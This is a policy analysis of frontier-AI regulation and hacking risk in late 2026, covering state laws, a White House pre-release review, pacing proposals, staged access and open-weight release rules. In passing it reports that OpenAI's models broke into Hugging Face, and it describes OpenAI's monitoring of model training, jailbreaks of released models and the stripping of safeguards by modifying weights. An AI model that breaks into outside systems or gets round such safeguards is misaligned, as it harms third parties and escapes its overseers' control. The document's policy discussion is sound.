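California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

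| Law | Applies from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws makes a developer wait before releasing a model. California's requires a report on each new model, but the developer can publish it as late as the day of deployment. Publication alone may not delay a release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day it disclosed AISI's partial jailbreak of the model.

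The European Union's AI Act also covers developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code advises developers of both open and closed models to put core safety measures in place before release. It adds that, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code advises them to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. These measures can add work before a release, but the code sets no minimum delay.

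The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

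### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of the models best at hacking. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

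Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

These storage rules should make theft harder. The review could also make jailbreaks harder if officials find weaknesses in the safeguards. But the administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves little time to fix serious flaws.

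The 30-day review also delays defenders outside the government. Glasswing's partners had 211 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A review that kept Mythos Preview from them for the first 30 days would have left them 181. A review does not shorten defenders' lead time when attackers' access also depends on the release date, as it does with a jailbreak, because both sides then start 30 days later. Government security teams could use the 30 days to check their own systems.

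An earlier draft of the order would have given some private defenders more lead time. According to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*, the draft gave the government access 90 days before public launch and also gave early access to banks and other operators of critical infrastructure. The 90 days are not directly comparable to the period in the signed order, which counts back from the release to trusted partners. That release may come well before the public launch.

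Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify its tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The administration's defenders cited national security and noted that the framework was still changing. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the government would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chilson has the better argument. Publishing the tests might help a developer train a model to pass them, or help an attacker see what officials fear, but describing who reviews a model and on what terms would do little to help either.

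Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the arrangement "de facto licensing". It is not formally licensing, because a company can decline. But the government suspended Fable 5 through export controls ten days after Trump signed the order, so a company has reason to wonder what might happen if it declines.

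The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release, although Mitchell reports that officials were considering adding them. The review therefore has no effect on open release, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro's abilities available to everyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Some smaller American developers didn't welcome the exemption and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look government-approved.

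### Compulsory testing

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for compulsory review of AI models, based on aviation, where a regulator can ground an aircraft that fails its safety tests. A qualified outside tester would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights to a high standard and test that protection regularly.

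The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommends that developers also write a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of power plants and aircraft already write them. For a public model with hacking ability, the developer might have to state how long its classifiers should withstand an expert attack, show the tests behind that figure and explain what happens when the classifiers fail.

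Such rules could close weak points that attackers would otherwise use on the first day, and better protection of weights would slow theft. Nobody can say in advance how much time that would gain. Defenders would have to wait for the results unless they could use the model during testing. ARI concedes that a safety case can constrain a developer's decision to release a model, including its weights, but has no effect on knowledge that spreads through research.

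A power to block releases is also open to political abuse. Amodei would limit it to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government already stopped a release without publishing its reasons when it suspended Fable 5, so the new power may expand its authority less than it seems to. A law with defined grounds and outside tests could restrain officials as well as companies.

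Congress also has to decide who should run the reviews. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge. According to Nolan, co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security agencies.

### Pacing: OpenAI's pause

Pacing means slowing the work that produces the next model, whereas review and testing apply to a model that already exists. OpenAI slowed this work in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

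OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to release. When OpenAI published the statement on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many experiments with Astra were waiting for more secure systems.

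OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Probes check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

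These measures address what went wrong at Hugging Face and may also make theft harder. They do little to lengthen or use the lead time, because a pause inside one company doesn't give defenders a model to work with or slow Moonshot or Z.ai, except to the extent that they were waiting to copy the result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the statement.

A company that imposes its own pause can also end it when a rival gets close. OpenAI's leaders appear to recognise this. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may outgrow human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

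### Pacing: Amodei's plan

On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new, much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

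Anthropic has adopted its own shorter wait of 14 days, which may grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

This wait would restrict only the model's use in AI research, so unlike the White House review, it would not have to delay defenders. A developer could give the model to software maintainers on the first day. The wait would postpone the next jump in hacking ability. Suppose a laboratory produces a much stronger model every six months and relies entirely on the newest one for its research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the interval to eight or nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would continue the research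 during the wait.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait wholly inadequate. Häggström assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That extra time would matter considerably to a hospital replacing old equipment. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait a first small step and an experiment, and it had no assurance that OpenAI would wait too.

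Developers the law doesn't cover are a harder problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after 148 days. If a 90-day wait had delayed Mythos 5 by the full 90 days and Moonshot had kept to its own schedule, the lag would have been 58 days. Defenders' lead would also have shrunk unless they had used the model during the wait. The actual effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. A company that trains its models mainly on Claude's answers would be delayed when Claude is, but one that makes its own advances would not. Amodei's September plan tried to address this with export controls on chips and negotiations with China.

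David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use. An annual audit does burden a company with 50 employees more than it burdens Anthropic.

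The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as Amodei's June proposal would do with a computing-power threshold. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. A threshold would also need a rule for a small company that gives Kimi K3.1 Pro extra training in hacking. Counting only the extra training would exempt a very capable model, while also counting Moonshot's original training would cover thousands of harmless adaptations.

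Sacks's charge fits the plan's audits and embedded evaluators better than it fits the wait, because audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. The wait most affects the company with the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic, while a small developer that never advances the frontier would never have to wait.

### Staged access as a common rule

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some defenders earlier or less restricted access to their models, but each company sets its own terms and can change them. A uniform rule would require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to let vetted defenders use it for a fixed period before its public release. Policy writers call this kind of advantage for defenders "differential access."

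Jailbreaks of the public version could not shorten the period, because that version would not be released until the period ended. Under a 60-day rule, vetted maintainers would have had GPT-5.5 for at least 60 days before the public could attempt a jailbreak like AISI's. The rule would also slow distillation, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy the Mythos models it withheld. It would not delay a rival's open-weight model, so a very long period would eventually stop protecting anyone.

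Defenders outside the vetted group would spend the 60 days without the model, while flaws that others had found in shared software waited for repair. In its action plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI argues for broader access because hacking ability is unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long. That is a good argument against restricting a model for a year, but a weaker one against giving a few weeks of early access to the people who maintain widely used software, since other defenders can benefit from their fixes.

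Under the June order, the government and the developers jointly choose who gets early access. Mondaq notes that the order also gives the government influence over which models need special treatment. Officials know which power companies and hospitals matter most, but they may also favour domestic or politically friendly organisations, and in August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. Many maintainers of open-source software live outside the United States, and if they cannot fix a flaw, it remains in American systems too. Developers are biased towards large customers, which are often the organisations they know best.

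Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might take over work like Glasswing's. Such a body could choose participants by published criteria, such as how many systems depend on a piece of software. It would still need advice from governments on critical infrastructure. It would also take time to set up, so it could not help with the next model unless it was in place beforehand.

Developers could also share identity checks. A security researcher approved by OpenAI would not have to be vetted again by Anthropic, and someone banned by one company for misuse could not simply move to another. The White House's April memorandum on distillation is a precedent. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the White House would encourage American developers to share more information to help them detect copying.

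If companies share records on their users, a researcher wrongly flagged as a criminal could lose access to every frontier model at once, and anyone who broke into the records would get a list of people who work on sensitive systems. Companies could reduce both risks by sharing only the result of an identity check, deciding for themselves whom to give access, and giving users a way to appeal.

### Conditions on open-weight releases

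Özcan and colleagues propose tiered openness, in which developers decide how widely to share a model based on evidence of its risks. A model with little potential for harm could be released to the public immediately. A more dangerous one could be shared with selected users under conditions, and its developer would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that it could reduce the risks. They also propose a role for governments, outside evaluators and the companies that fund or host models, because in 2025 one company could freely publish what another considered too dangerous to release.

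For hacking, such an assessment would have to test what a skilled attacker could get the model to do by modifying its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Since no known safeguard reliably survives modification, a strict assessor in autumn 2026 would probably have blocked the public release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In practice, tiered openness could become a ban on publishing the most capable models.

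That would hurt defenders in Hugging Face's position, who need a capable model they can run themselves. An intermediate tier could let vetted organisations download a model under contract. But any recipient could leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA, and a contract gives little protection after a leak. Özcan and colleagues mention that Chinese users allegedly adapted Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

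A less drastic proposal is a fixed delay, in which the developer would offer the model through its own service for a set period, give defenders early access, and then publish the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay in August was a short version of this. A 90-day delay would match the time that security researchers usually give software companies to fix a flaw before publishing it.

A delay helps only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. If Z.ai had waited 90 days from its announcement on 14 August, it would have published GLM-5.3 on 12 November, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The longer delay would have gained about two months over what actually happened, and less if another open-weight model of similar ability had come out sooner. Two months would still give a typical company, which takes 43 days to install a critical fix, enough time to do so,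 provided that defenders get the model at the start of the delay and the fixes are ready in time.

Developers of open models object that a delay would lose them users to rivals who publish immediately. A rule that applied to all open developers would remove much of this disadvantage, so its value depends heavily on whether it covers developers in China.

### Reaching developers in China

American officials have considered several ways to deal with Chinese open-weight models. One was to use the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from accessing listed companies' models without a licence. Another was an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A third was an official advisory against using the models. Axios reports that the administration had adopted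 none of these by early August, and its *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a long-running internal dispute over them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes the three steps in its title as US policy for such models.

All these tools bind only people who obey American law. A bank or a company investigating a break-in would stop using GLM-5.3, but a ransomware group could keep running the copy it had already downloaded. Restrictions might delay Chinese developers' next models by reducing their income, but that effect is indirect and probably slow. Many American companies also use Chinese models because they are cheap, and would have to pay more or do without.

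The EU has similar leverage, because the AI Act applies to developers outside the EU if they offer their models on the European market. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply, but it could instead give up those customers and publish the weights.

Export controls on chips act earlier, by making a frontier model more expensive to build or copy. They did not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from being developed, but nobody knows how much sooner it would have arrived without them.

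Only China's government could order Chinese companies to hold back weights. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover open and closed models but, according to Özcan and colleagues, focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. A source told Axios that the American framework relies on companies wanting Washington's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that." But criminals can also download GLM-5.3 to attack China's hospitals and power stations. Z.ai gave Chinese security firms time to look for flaws before it published the weights, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees some value in a delay. Amodei mentions in his November essay that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to give 30 or 60 days' notice before a release would restrict each side less than a ban, though each would need a way to check that the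 other was complying.

### Faster repair and help for poorer defenders

Defenders can repair faster without agreement from anyone in China. If a company cuts its time to install a fix from 43 days to 14, it gains 29 days whether attackers download, jailbreak or steal their model. It keeps that gain when the next model arrives, while a delay has to start again with each release.

The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. Anthropic found in November that many of its own reports duplicated others. Sending maintainers one confirmed report instead of several unconfirmed ones could save them a great deal of effort and let them start on fixes sooner.

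The order also told CISA to issue binding instructions that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA can set short deadlines for federal agencies, as it did for php2shell, but it has no such authority over private hospitals. For rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the order told CISA to make security tools easier to get, including the strongest frontier models where appropriate.

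The order's weak point is funding. It provides no new money and asks officials to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds for developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. Detection is already the fastest part of the process. The open-source maintainers in Anthropic's programme would have to patch about 12 flaws a day, four times their recent pace, to clear their November backlog within a year, even with no new reports. Grants that paid maintainers to check reports and to write and test fixes would help more than further scanning credits.

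A rural hospital may have nobody free to read a vulnerability scanner's results or take a machine out of service at night to update it. Free access to a frontier model doesn't solve that staff shortage, but a team shared by several hospitals might. Governments could also require suppliers to provide security fixes for medical equipment for as long as hospitals normally use it. Where no fix exists, staff can still separate an old machine from the internet and the rest of the network, which reduces the damage an intruder can do.

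The clearinghouse creates its own risk because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. The NSA, which helps run it, also exploits flaws to spy on foreign targets, so companies may suspect that some reports will wait longer than they should. These concerns have a precedent in the WannaCry ransomware, which used a leaked exploit widely attributed to the NSA. The order puts the Treasury in charge and makes participation voluntary, but this helps only a little. The clearinghouse could reassure companies more by passing each confirmed flaw to the maintainer immediately, keeping technical details only as long as it needs them, and publishing how long repairs take.
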